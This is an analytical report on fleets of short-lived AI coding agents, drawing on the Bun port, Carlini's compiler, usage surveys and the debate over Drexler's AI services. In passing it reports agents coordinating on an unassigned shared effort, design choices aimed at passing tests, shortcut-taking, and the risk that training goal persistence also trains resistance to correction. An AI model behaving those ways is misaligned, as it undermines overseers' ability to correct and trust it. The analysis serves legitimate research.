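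Other figures differ too. Anthropic puts the new program at about 750,000 lines, while Sumner's merged change added 1,009,272. By July, Sumner counted about 780,000 lines of Rust, so the merged total probably includes things other than finished Rust code. Anthropic says 99.8% of the tests passed, while Sumner reports 100% before he merged. Anthropic's figure may come from an earlier stage. The Pragmatic Engineer gives about 1,600 compiler errors, apparently dropping a zero from Sumner's 16,000.

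The $165,000 covers only tokens at list prices. It leaves out Sumner's time and everything after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review and continuous automated testing with random inputs.

Most of the 11 days went into making the translated code work. In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 of more than 4,000 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 were failing. As in Carlini's project, agents could divide up the failing tests without much planning.

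One of the faults that survived shows how work can be missed when one short-lived agent leaves it for another. An agent translating Bun's code for storing file names didn't have the right size for a block of memory, so it put in 64 and left a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, which was 2,048, but no later agent did. The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. The comment was accurate, but nobody was responsible for acting on it, and the tests evidently didn't use enough file names to reveal the problem.

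Anthropic has since reported that individual developers at the company ported ten more packages to new languages in a single month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. This suggests the Bun port wasn't a fluke, but all these projects were the same kind of work, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

### Conditions for splitting

These cases suggest four conditions for splitting a job. Its parts should depend little on one another, the rules for how they fit together should stay fixed while agents work, checking a part should take much less work than producing it, and agents should need little judgement beyond what has been written down.

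The kernel and Minecraft tasks failed because they lacked independent parts. When every agent faces the same bug or has to wait for the previous step, extra agents add cost but no progress.

Fixed agreements matter more as a fleet grows, because any pair of agents can make incompatible choices. Two agents form one pair, while 64 agents form 2,016. If the main choices are set out in a guide that doesn't change, each agent only has to follow the guide. The pairs in CooperBench had no such guide and had to negotiate while both agents were already writing.

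The time spent checking can cancel the whole benefit. If a person could carefully review 500 lines an hour, reading the million lines in the Bun change would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. That is a third of the effort Sumner thinks a manual port would have needed. Bun's existing tests made most of this reading unnecessary.

Unwritten judgement is hard to delegate because a worker can't get from a handoff what the planner left out, as Tran and Kiela's inequality implies. A good verifier helps, since a worker that guesses wrong can find out and try again, but only if the test covers what was left out.

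The Bun port meets all four conditions fairly well, with the circular dependencies as the main exception. Its files were mostly separate, the old program already defined how they fitted together, and the old tests could check the new code. Sumner also removed much of the need for judgement by asking for a close copy of the Zig code and leaving any redesign until after the release.

Turning Carlini's compiler into a replacement for GCC fails most of these conditions. Fixes to one part kept breaking others, so the parts weren't independent. The 16-bit code had to fit within a size limit, and every instruction counted toward it, so there was no single failing piece for an agent to claim. The compiler already passed 99% of most test suites, so further testing could reveal little. The remaining work was largely design, and the same agents and harness that had written most of a compiler in two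 weeks made little progress on it.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, saw the same weakness in the code. In a review quoted in *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), he compares the compiler to "a competent textbook implementation" and finds design choices that seem aimed at passing tests rather than building general abstractions. Splitting the work probably makes this problem worse, because a worker assigned one failing test has little reason to reconsider the design. However, a single agent working towards the same tests might well have made the same choices.

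All this supports Yan's objection that the showcase projects had unusually clear measures of success. Carlini had GCC and its tests, Cursor's database had millions of queries with known answers, and Bun had its own earlier version. Fleets are still useful within that limit, because companies have a lot of old code to move and much of it comes with tests. Engineers can also create some of the missing conditions, as Carlini did for the kernel. That takes skill, and Willison (2026) calls the Bun port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Creating those conditions is hardest for a new product, where people often learn what they want only by trying early versions, so the test a fleet would need can't be written at the start.

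## What buyers run today

Most buyers' agents still work in short stretches with a person close by. The evidence comes from a survey of deployed agents and from usage data that AI companies publish about their own products. Some users now run several agents at once, but the data seldom show whether those agents share a goal. People can't review everything the agents produce.

### Ten steps, then a person

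Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest study of agents in ordinary companies, *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results use only the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Of these, 60 said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. About 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five. With 60 answers, the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

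Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through a summit and an online course at Berkeley, an industry meetup, and professional networks such as LinkedIn. These respondents were probably keener on agents than people at the average company. The survey also gives an agent with a few hundred users the same weight as one with a million. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

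One of the 20 teams interviewed has an agent that helps doctors get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. The developers chose these subtasks, and the agent decides how to do each one. Sixteen of the teams used fixed workflows like this, some with more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

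These companies had therefore already split their work into bounded pieces, but without a fleet or a planner. A developer divided the job once, usually by copying an existing business process, and the agent follows that division for every case.

The teams limited how much their agents did on their own, mainly because they didn't trust them to be reliable, and most had no quick way to check the work. The insurance team learns of a mistake when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Coding agents were a rare exception, since compilers and tests can check their output immediately. Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people. Many of the agents had time to do more, because two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

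The survey closed in October 2025, before the large fleets of 2026. The best models the interviewed teams mentioned were Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and step limits may well have risen since. A survey by Anthropic found that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage work, including 16% that use them for processes spanning several teams. But multi-stage work could run as a fixed workflow, a single agent or a fleet, so these figures don't show which the organisations chose.

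### How long agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds for several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell slightly, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users gave Claude smaller jobs.

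An agent usually keeps its record from one turn to the next, so a person who answers a question every half hour could keep one agent on a task all day without a single long turn. Subagents also shorten turns by doing parts of the work at the same time. The figures cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types the requests, so they would exclude an overnight loop started by a script, where many of the longest jobs probably run.

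Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Claude took about ten actions per request on average, and occasionally more than 100. People made about 70% of the planning decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude also made most of the planning decisions, it averaged 16 actions per request.

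The ten steps in Pan and colleagues' survey reflect limits that developers of production systems set in advance, whereas Claude Code users can let the agent run without a set limit. These users also tend to return to the agent after about ten actions, which suggests that company rules aren't the only reason runs are short.

Users give Claude more freedom to act as they gain experience. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch and step in instead of approving each action. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. That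 is plausible, but users may also have good reason to stop an agent early, since a mistake in a real project does more harm than a failed test.

There is clearly some demand for longer runs. OpenAI publishes advice on keeping Codex on one task for many hours. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its own research and development work in August 2026. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

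Supervision still matters on longer tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks that its own researchers gave to agents and that would take a person four to eight hours. Over half of the successful ones involved at least one intervention. The agents might have succeeded without it, but OpenAI's researchers are expert users with early access to the best models, and even they usually didn't get half a day's work or more from an agent they left alone.

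### Agents side by side

The clearest measurement of how much agent time one group uses also comes from OpenAI's researchers. Until June 2026, their agents together ran for fewer hours than the researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, roughly the total from one agent running around the clock, three running through office hours, or a hundred running for 15 minutes each. OpenAI adds that a growing number of researchers have four or more agents running at once at some point in the day, so some of the total comes from parallel work. The count of simultaneous agents includes subagents, so a researcher with four unrelated jobs looks the same as one whose single agent has started three subagents.

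Anthropic's staff may be further along. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. He places Anthropic on the third step and moving towards the fourth, where hundreds or thousands of agents run and Claude starts most of them. But employees of AI companies don't pay for the models as customers do, and few buyers would approve as much usage for each member of staff. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

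Yan reports that use of Devin by Cognition's largest corporate clients grew about eightfold in the six months to April 2026. This figure covers total use, so the growth could come from more employees, more tasks or longer tasks as well as from fleets. Some customers had written scripts that let one Devin manage others, and many had their coding and reviewing agents work back and forth. But Yan says that most ideas for swarms in which several agents write at the same time still see little real adoption. He has a commercial reason to hold this view, since Cognition sells a more structured alternative, but he also sees what its customers do.

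Few ordinary Claude Code sessions are mainly about directing other agents. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, testing code and orchestrating agents or automated pipelines together made up 5%. The share of sessions that used several agents could be higher, because the study gave each session only one label. For example, a session that used ten subagents to build a program might be labeled as building.

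Amplifying (2026), which tracks the pull requests that coding agents submit to public projects, found about 89,000 a week from Cursor's background agents. In another edition, Amplifying (2026) reports that Google's Jules went from 12,900 pull requests in September to 230,000 in May. Services like these make it easy to start many agents, but a pull request usually contains one limited change. The totals are probably mostly small, largely unrelated jobs, as when Willison had six agents each update a different add-on.

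Amplifying's counts are also a poor basis for ranking the products. Command-line work in Codex leaves no public mark, most work in Cursor's editor went unlabelled until 2026, and GitHub sells Copilot largely to companies whose code is private. Copilot has 4.7 million paid seats, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents each user runs.

Whether agents share a goal or do separate jobs affects who combines and checks their work. In Carlini's compiler project, the agents merged their own work and tests checked the result. When a developer sends out ten unrelated jobs, the changes only have to fit the codebase as usual, but by default somebody has to read all ten.

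### The queue for review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through this change. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on use. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, using a panel of 802 developers.

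Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for only a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing each developer before and after adopting the tools and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so this estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

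The company also had more active developers by then, so its total pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The company handed much of the checking to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

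People were still reviewing more than before. If all these changes are measured from early 2025, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds. But the number with no human review rose about ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

The extra code didn't visibly break things. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and soon after merging AI-written changes they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss failures in running systems and code that becomes hard to maintain. So at this company, human review limited output only while the company required it. It may take years to learn whether relaxing that requirement was wise.

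Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects from 224 organisations and looked separately at 42 "fleet operators", whose accounts each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter, or nearly five per working day. Another person reviewed fewer than 30% of those pull requests, compared with about 80% of the ones from ordinary contributors that showed no sign of AI. But the label depends only on volume, and such accounts already had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so it also covers older kinds of automation. When they restricted the comparison to projects that were active throughout, the recent rate for these accounts was about 40%.

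Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for those without. Some of the pull requests without signs were probably AI-written too, but reviewers may also have had less time for everyone's code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

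### From code to finished software

The gains from AI shrink between the pull request and the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task and work on it alone.

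| Tools adopted | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% |
| Both, and autonomous agents | 180% |

With all three, developers worked on 50% more projects, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort.

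To see how strong this limit is, suppose code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of a stage is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(-1/3)

where A is the code that arrives and H is the human effort at that stage. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. If that output then goes through a second stage of the same kind, the final gain is 10%. A larger fleet increases A, so by this estimate its owner would soon gain more from a few extra hours of human attention than from more agents.

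The 30% increase in releases, however, comes from autocomplete, which added about 10%, and interactive agents, which added about 20%, so it doesn't measure the effect of fleets. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer and colleagues calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. They also modeled the later stages as human work. The company that He and colleagues studied had already given much of one such stage to AI reviewers, and if that works well elsewhere, the limit will loosen.

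More releases don't guarantee more users either. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of them. Many of the extra apps had almost no users. They might be low quality, or people might need time to find them.

Single agents face this bottleneck too. OpenAI's 25-hour run with a single agent produced about 30,000 lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 60 hours to review it carefully, more than twice as long as the agent took to write it. A fleet reaches the bottleneck sooner because it writes faster. Reviewing ten unrelated changes may also be more tiring than reviewing one long, connected piece of work, but neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues recorded how many agents had produced the code, so their data can't be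 used to test this.

### What usage figures leave out

None of these sources divides spending between fleets and long single runs. Providers charge for tokens or sell subscriptions, and a million tokens on the same model cost the same whether one agent or fifty use them. The company in He and colleagues' study spent $42 per developer on Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026, but the study doesn't record how much of the increase went to parallel work. Anthropic couldn't easily divide its business customers' spending this way either, because it says it has no reliable way to tell which of their requests belong to the same agent session.

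Counting runs or sessions instead of money would mislead, because a fleet produces many more of them than a single agent does for the same work. The translation stage of the Bun rewrite alone would add 5,792 short runs, lowering the median run length even though they all served one long project. The median can therefore be low even when fleets are doing a lot of long-horizon work.

The way people use a tool also depends on its maker's defaults, which can lead to short runs or parallel agents that the user didn't choose. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting, and some harnesses start subagents without the user requesting them.

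Even when companies choose deliberately, their choices depend on what is available to buy. A company might run many short-lived agents because it likes the speed, or because no single agent is yet reliable enough to leave alone for a week. Telling these reasons apart would require offering buyers both options at the same price and quality, which none of these studies did.

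## Where a fleet keeps its goal, and which abilities that rewards

When a long project is split among short-lived agents, each agent has to pursue a goal for less time. The third view is that the project itself still needs a goal for as long as it lasts. Someone or something has to decide what comes next, whether the pieces serve the purpose and when the job is finished, and an agent that sees only one subtask can't decide these things. In its strongest form, the view is that the fleet, its harness and its files together make up one long-running agent, with the short-lived agents as its parts. A customer who buys a week of work from a fleet is then also buying a week of goal pursuit, even if no agent lasts an hour.

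Put like that, the view risks being trivially true, because every finished project had a goal somewhere. It becomes more informative when we ask where the goal was and what would have happened to the project without it.

### Five places for a goal

A fleet can keep its goal in a planner, a written specification, a test suite, shared notes or a person's head, and most projects use several of these at once.

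Lin writes that the root planner in Cursor's final browser design "owns the entire scope of the user's instructions". Cursor's first fleet, whose agents avoided the hard tasks with or without locks, shows roughly what happens without such a planner. Losing a planner halfway through a run might matter less than having none, since a new one could continue from the instructions and the code if the old one had left enough in writing. The combined planner and executor that Cursor tried along the way had no need to write down its plan, so stopping it would have lost the plan.

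Carlini used no planner for his C compiler and enforced no process for managing high-level goals. A loop gave every new agent the same prompt, which described the problem and told the agent to break it into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. A project can evidently do without a planner as long as its failing tests already divide the work.

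The written specification is harder to do without. If somebody had deleted Carlini's prompt, a new agent could have guessed the general aim from the half-built compiler and the large set of tests. It would have had more trouble working out conditions such as using no outside libraries, because a rule against something leaves little trace in the code.

The wording of a specification also matters more for a fleet than for one assistant. Lin compares the browser fleet to an ordinary coding agent with orders of magnitude more time and computing power, which amplifies any weakness in the instructions. He found that banning unfinished code worked better than reminding agents to finish it, and that asking a planner for 20 to 100 tasks made it much more ambitious than asking for "many". Agents given a list of specific things to do tended to neglect whatever wasn't on it. Lin draws these lessons from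 experience and gives no measurements. Reference material didn't fix the agents' priorities either. Willison noticed that the browser's repository included copies of official web standards, yet the agents still put effort into features that few pages use.

Without its tests, the compiler project would have had no list of remaining faults and no reliable way to notice new ones. Carlini thinks the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", since otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, he added an automatic check to keep agents from breaking features that already worked. He partly made up for what the tests missed by giving some agents standing assignments, such as merging duplicated code or criticising the overall design. But he had asked for a compiler written from scratch, and a test that only checks whether Linux starts would pass even though the compiler borrowed GCC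 for the 16-bit step.

Carlini's agents got their goal from the prompt and the tests, and their shared progress notes mostly recorded the state of the work. Deleting the notes would probably have slowed the project without changing its direction. The agents would have spent longer working out where things stood and would have retried approaches that had failed.

Nobody intervened while Cursor's browser fleet was running. Between runs, people changed the project's goal, which no agent did. For example, they decided that speed mattered. If they had left for good, the fleet would have kept working towards the goal as written, including its mistakes.

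People can also lose track of a goal. In February 2026, Willison wrote that he had reached "parallel agent psychosis" and had lost a whole feature. He knew it had existed the day before but couldn't find it in any of his copies of the code. He had been building it in a temporary folder when his computer crashed, and Claude Code could recover it from the logs of the old session.

Only one of these five places, the planner, is a model. If the goal is mainly in the other four, the agents on a project can work toward it for weeks even if nobody has trained a model to pursue a goal for that long.

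### Keeping a goal and taking it up afresh

Keeping a goal and taking one up afresh are different abilities, though two weeks of either can look the same from outside. An agent keeps a goal when the goal continues to guide it through hours of its own work, including setbacks, side issues and summaries of its record. To take up a goal afresh, an agent with no record reads the goal, works out the current state of the work and takes a sensible next step.

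Carlini's agents worked toward the same goal over nearly 2,000 sessions and generated about 140 million output tokens. An average agent therefore had to keep pursuing the goal for about 70,000 tokens, or one two-thousandth of the project's output.

Restarting agents makes the ability to keep a goal over a long run less important, and the ability to understand a written goal more important. Suppose a lone agent has a 1% chance each hour of losing its goal and never recovers it. The chance that it still has the goal after 200 hours is 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). Now suppose the harness starts a new agent every two hours, and each new agent has a 3% chance of misunderstanding the written goal, plus the same 1% hourly chance of losing it. The chance that an agent is pursuing the right goal at the end of its session is 95% (0.97 × 0.99²), and this doesn't fall as the run goes on.

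| Change | Lone agent after 200 hours | New agent every two hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 95.1% |
| Half the hourly chance of losing the goal | 37% | 96.0% |
| Half the chance of misunderstanding it at the start | – | 96.5% |

Better persistence nearly triples the lone agent's chance but barely changes the fleet's. With restarts, improving how well agents understand the goal at the start helps slightly more than improving how well they hold on to it by the same proportion.

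This protection depends on the written goal staying the same. If agents can edit it, and each has a 1% chance of changing its meaning, the original survives 100 sessions only 37% of the time. After a change, every later agent would faithfully follow the altered version. It therefore makes sense to keep the goal in a file that agents can read but not change, and to let them edit only the record of progress. The restarts also don't help with the roughly 3% of sessions that begin with a misunderstanding, so a verifier has to catch what those agents produce.

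Restarts also don't remove the need for persistence within a session. Carlini reports that Claude, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of making progress. Cursor's agents occasionally ran far too long, and in January Lin wrote that even with planners in charge, the system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision.

When each agent takes up a goal afresh, the goal persists in a text that people can read, and anyone who edits the text redirects every later agent. A model that keeps a goal for days has to resist distraction, and a developer who trains for that may find it hard to avoid also training some resistance to correction. That is a reason to prefer restarts, but they do not guarantee that agents will accept correction, because a tendency acquired in training is present at every start, even without memory. In August 2026, METR reported that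 hundreds of supposedly separate agents had joined one effort that nobody had assigned to them, so giving agents short lives does not reliably prevent them from sharing an aim.

### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Starting again helps with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. It doesn't help if every attempt goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing their error into two parts:

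error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of the answers around that average. The main measure, called error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no pattern.

For software repairs, the study recorded which of a task's tests each attempt passed. If a task has ten tests, a model that always fails the same two and a model that fails each test at random a fifth of the time both have an error of 0.20. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model's error consists of 0.04 bias (0.2²) and 0.16 variance (0.2 × 0.8), so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%.

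Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain this pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts varied more, even though they were about as accurate as the short ones.

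Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models got larger. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

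If the same is true over several days, an agent that goes wrong will more often wander than work steadily towards a wrong goal. That would help fleets with reliable verifiers, because a second attempt would have a real chance of avoiding the first one's mistake. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each exam question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. They call averaging impractical for agents that act in the world, because these agents usually can't undo their changes. Software is a partial exception, because a harness can give each attempt its own copy of the code and discard the bad ones.

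None of their experiments lasted days, and the models date from 2025. Error-incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise even as a model makes fewer errors. More importantly, the measure compares separate attempts, so an agent that steadily pursued one wrong aim throughout a run and a different one in the next would count as incoherent, even though each run would be coherent in the way that worries people.

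Hägele and colleagues also believe that the objectives in their tasks were sound. They worry that the part of the bias caused by a wrong training objective will come to dominate as models improve. A fleet's written goal raises a similar problem. Lin says that agents follow their instructions to the end, whether those instructions are good or bad. If the specification is wrong, every new agent reads the same mistake, so restarting agents doesn't average it out.

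### Drexler's services and their critics

People debated whether bounded AI systems could replace one general agent well before these fleets existed. Eric Drexler argued that they could in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each for some kind of task, such as translation. One service develops new services, so the collection can expand to cover whatever people want done, without any single agent having to be general. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Agents can be among the products, and the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him as calling them "a class of service-providing products" and not a necessary engine of progress.

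*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues against a more restrictive idea, in which AI only supplies information and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern thinks agents would win for two reasons. They are better at acting, which gives their owners an economic advantage, and they can learn to direct their own learning and thinking, and so become better than passive systems even at thinking. A defender of Drexler could reply to the second point that a separate service can make those improvements.

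In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will surpass people in many ways before any single system does. But he expects the services to converge on something like one goal-directed agent, and thinks Drexler may have described the first stage of AI better than the later stage in which it becomes really dangerous. A summary of Drexler's report on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, similarly predicts that services will come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power, but that a single agent will outperform them at most tasks once someone can build it.

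As of 2026, Gwern's economic argument has held up well in programming, where developers have moved from assistants that suggest code to agents that write and run it. This counts against AI that only advises, but not against Drexler's services, which can also act.

Drexler's main claim has partial support, since agents with bounded tasks together produced a working compiler. However, the agents were not much like the services he imagined, which were systems with limited purposes. Each agent ran a general model that could have attempted any other job in the project, and only its instructions and the harness limited it to one file or one bug.

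Cursor arrived by trial and error at one planner responsible for the whole scope, without setting out to build a unified agent. This looks like a small case of the convergence Ngo expects. Carlini's compiler is a counterexample, at least while the tests could guide the agents. No large project has yet fairly tested the prediction that a single agent will eventually do better, and evidence from coding tools can't show which picture will fit a more dangerous period.

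### Rewards for workers

Developers select for abilities when they train models and again when they choose among them. Cursor still valued persistence when choosing models, even if most agents in a fleet live for only an hour. In January, Lin wrote that the choice of model matters for extremely long tasks, and he preferred GPT-5.2 for "keeping focus, avoiding drift" and carrying out instructions completely. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early, take shortcuts and hand back control.

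This weakens the simple version of the selection argument but doesn't refute it. A worker that gives up halfway through a small task is also useless, so Cursor may have been rewarding models that finish what they start, which is less demanding than holding a goal for days. Lin again gives no measurements. Lin also reports in the same post that GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. Being good at coding doesn't seem to guarantee being good at dividing up a project, and Cursor began choosing a different model for each role.

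### Rewards for planners

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), is the most detailed published account of training a planner. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. It trained only the planner, which it calls the orchestrator. The subagents were copies of earlier versions of the model and stayed fixed during this stage.

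Moonshot froze them because the result of a team effort says little about each member. A right answer may include a subagent's mistake, and a wrong one may include plenty of good work. If everything were learning at once, training could strengthen the wrong behaviour and become unstable. With the subagents fixed, their reports are simply information that the orchestrator has to deal with, like the results of a web search. The reward for each attempt is

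r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because early in training it tends to do everything itself and never learns whether splitting the work would help. But the orchestrator could also earn that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result counts.

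Moonshot also limits what it calls critical steps. At each stage, it counts only the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start four subagents, which need 10, 12, 15 and 40 steps. The stage uses 78 steps in total but only 41 critical steps. Splitting the 40-step subtask evenly between two subagents reduces the critical steps to 21, but adding ten subagents to do trivial tasks doesn't reduce them at all.

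This reward favours a planner that divides work evenly and gets the answer quickly. It does not reward holding a goal over a long time. Kimi reports that in one of the main tests, the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, the orchestrator was limited to 15 steps and each subagent to 100, so a planner responsible for the whole goal may still be short-lived.

On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. A single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so discarding history accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. The swarm also gained 6.3 points on WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, and 16.7 points on Moonshot's own benchmark, which the company designed to reward parallel work. It reached a given score on WideSearch three to four and a half times faster than the single agent. Speed is the clearer advantage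 here, and Moonshot's training tasks favoured it because they were hard for one agent to finish within the step limits.

A planner that runs many subagents at once does not necessarily split the work well. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares the average number of subagents a planner keeps running with the time it saves over doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on how well the planner avoided waiting and repeated work.

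Moonshot may not be typical. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists K2.5 as its only public industrial case where the company explicitly says it trained the orchestrator this way. The survey includes OpenAI's Codex as a product with parallel agents, but doesn't claim that OpenAI has published a training objective for them. Other companies may train planners for days-long projects without saying so.

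Yan says that Cognition's child agents don't pass discoveries to other agents by default because the models it uses haven't trained in environments that required it. He attributes manager agents' overly detailed instructions to training on small delegated tasks. He is also reasonably confident that training can teach a weaker model when to consult a stronger one, and Cognition plans to train its own models for this. If he is right, demand for fleets will reward knowing what another agent needs to be told, in addition to local competence and persistence.

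### Rewards for whole systems

A buyer judges the finished product and doesn't much care whether the goal was kept in a model or a file. A developer can therefore improve a system without improving any model in it. Carlini worked mainly on the tests, and Lin concluded that prompts mattered more than the harness or the models. If a better specification is cheaper than a more persistent model, judging the finished product rewards developers for improving the specification.

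Whether fleets weaken the pressure to build models that hold goals for days depends largely on whether the same model plans and does the work. If it does, training it to plan gives every worker the same abilities, whether or not the workers need them. Moonshot's orchestrator and subagents, for example, are versions of one model. When buyers combine an expensive planner with cheap workers, as Cursor did for its database, most agents only need to be good at their own small tasks. Money would still go into better planners, since planning was most of the cost of Cursor's cheapest run. But that spending need not favor models that hold goals for days, because a planner can also restart from written instructions.

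The demand for persistence should last longest in work whose state nobody manages to write down, such as METR's example of debugging a complicated system. A new agent can read a list of the earlier attempts but may still lack what the last agent had half understood and not yet put into words.
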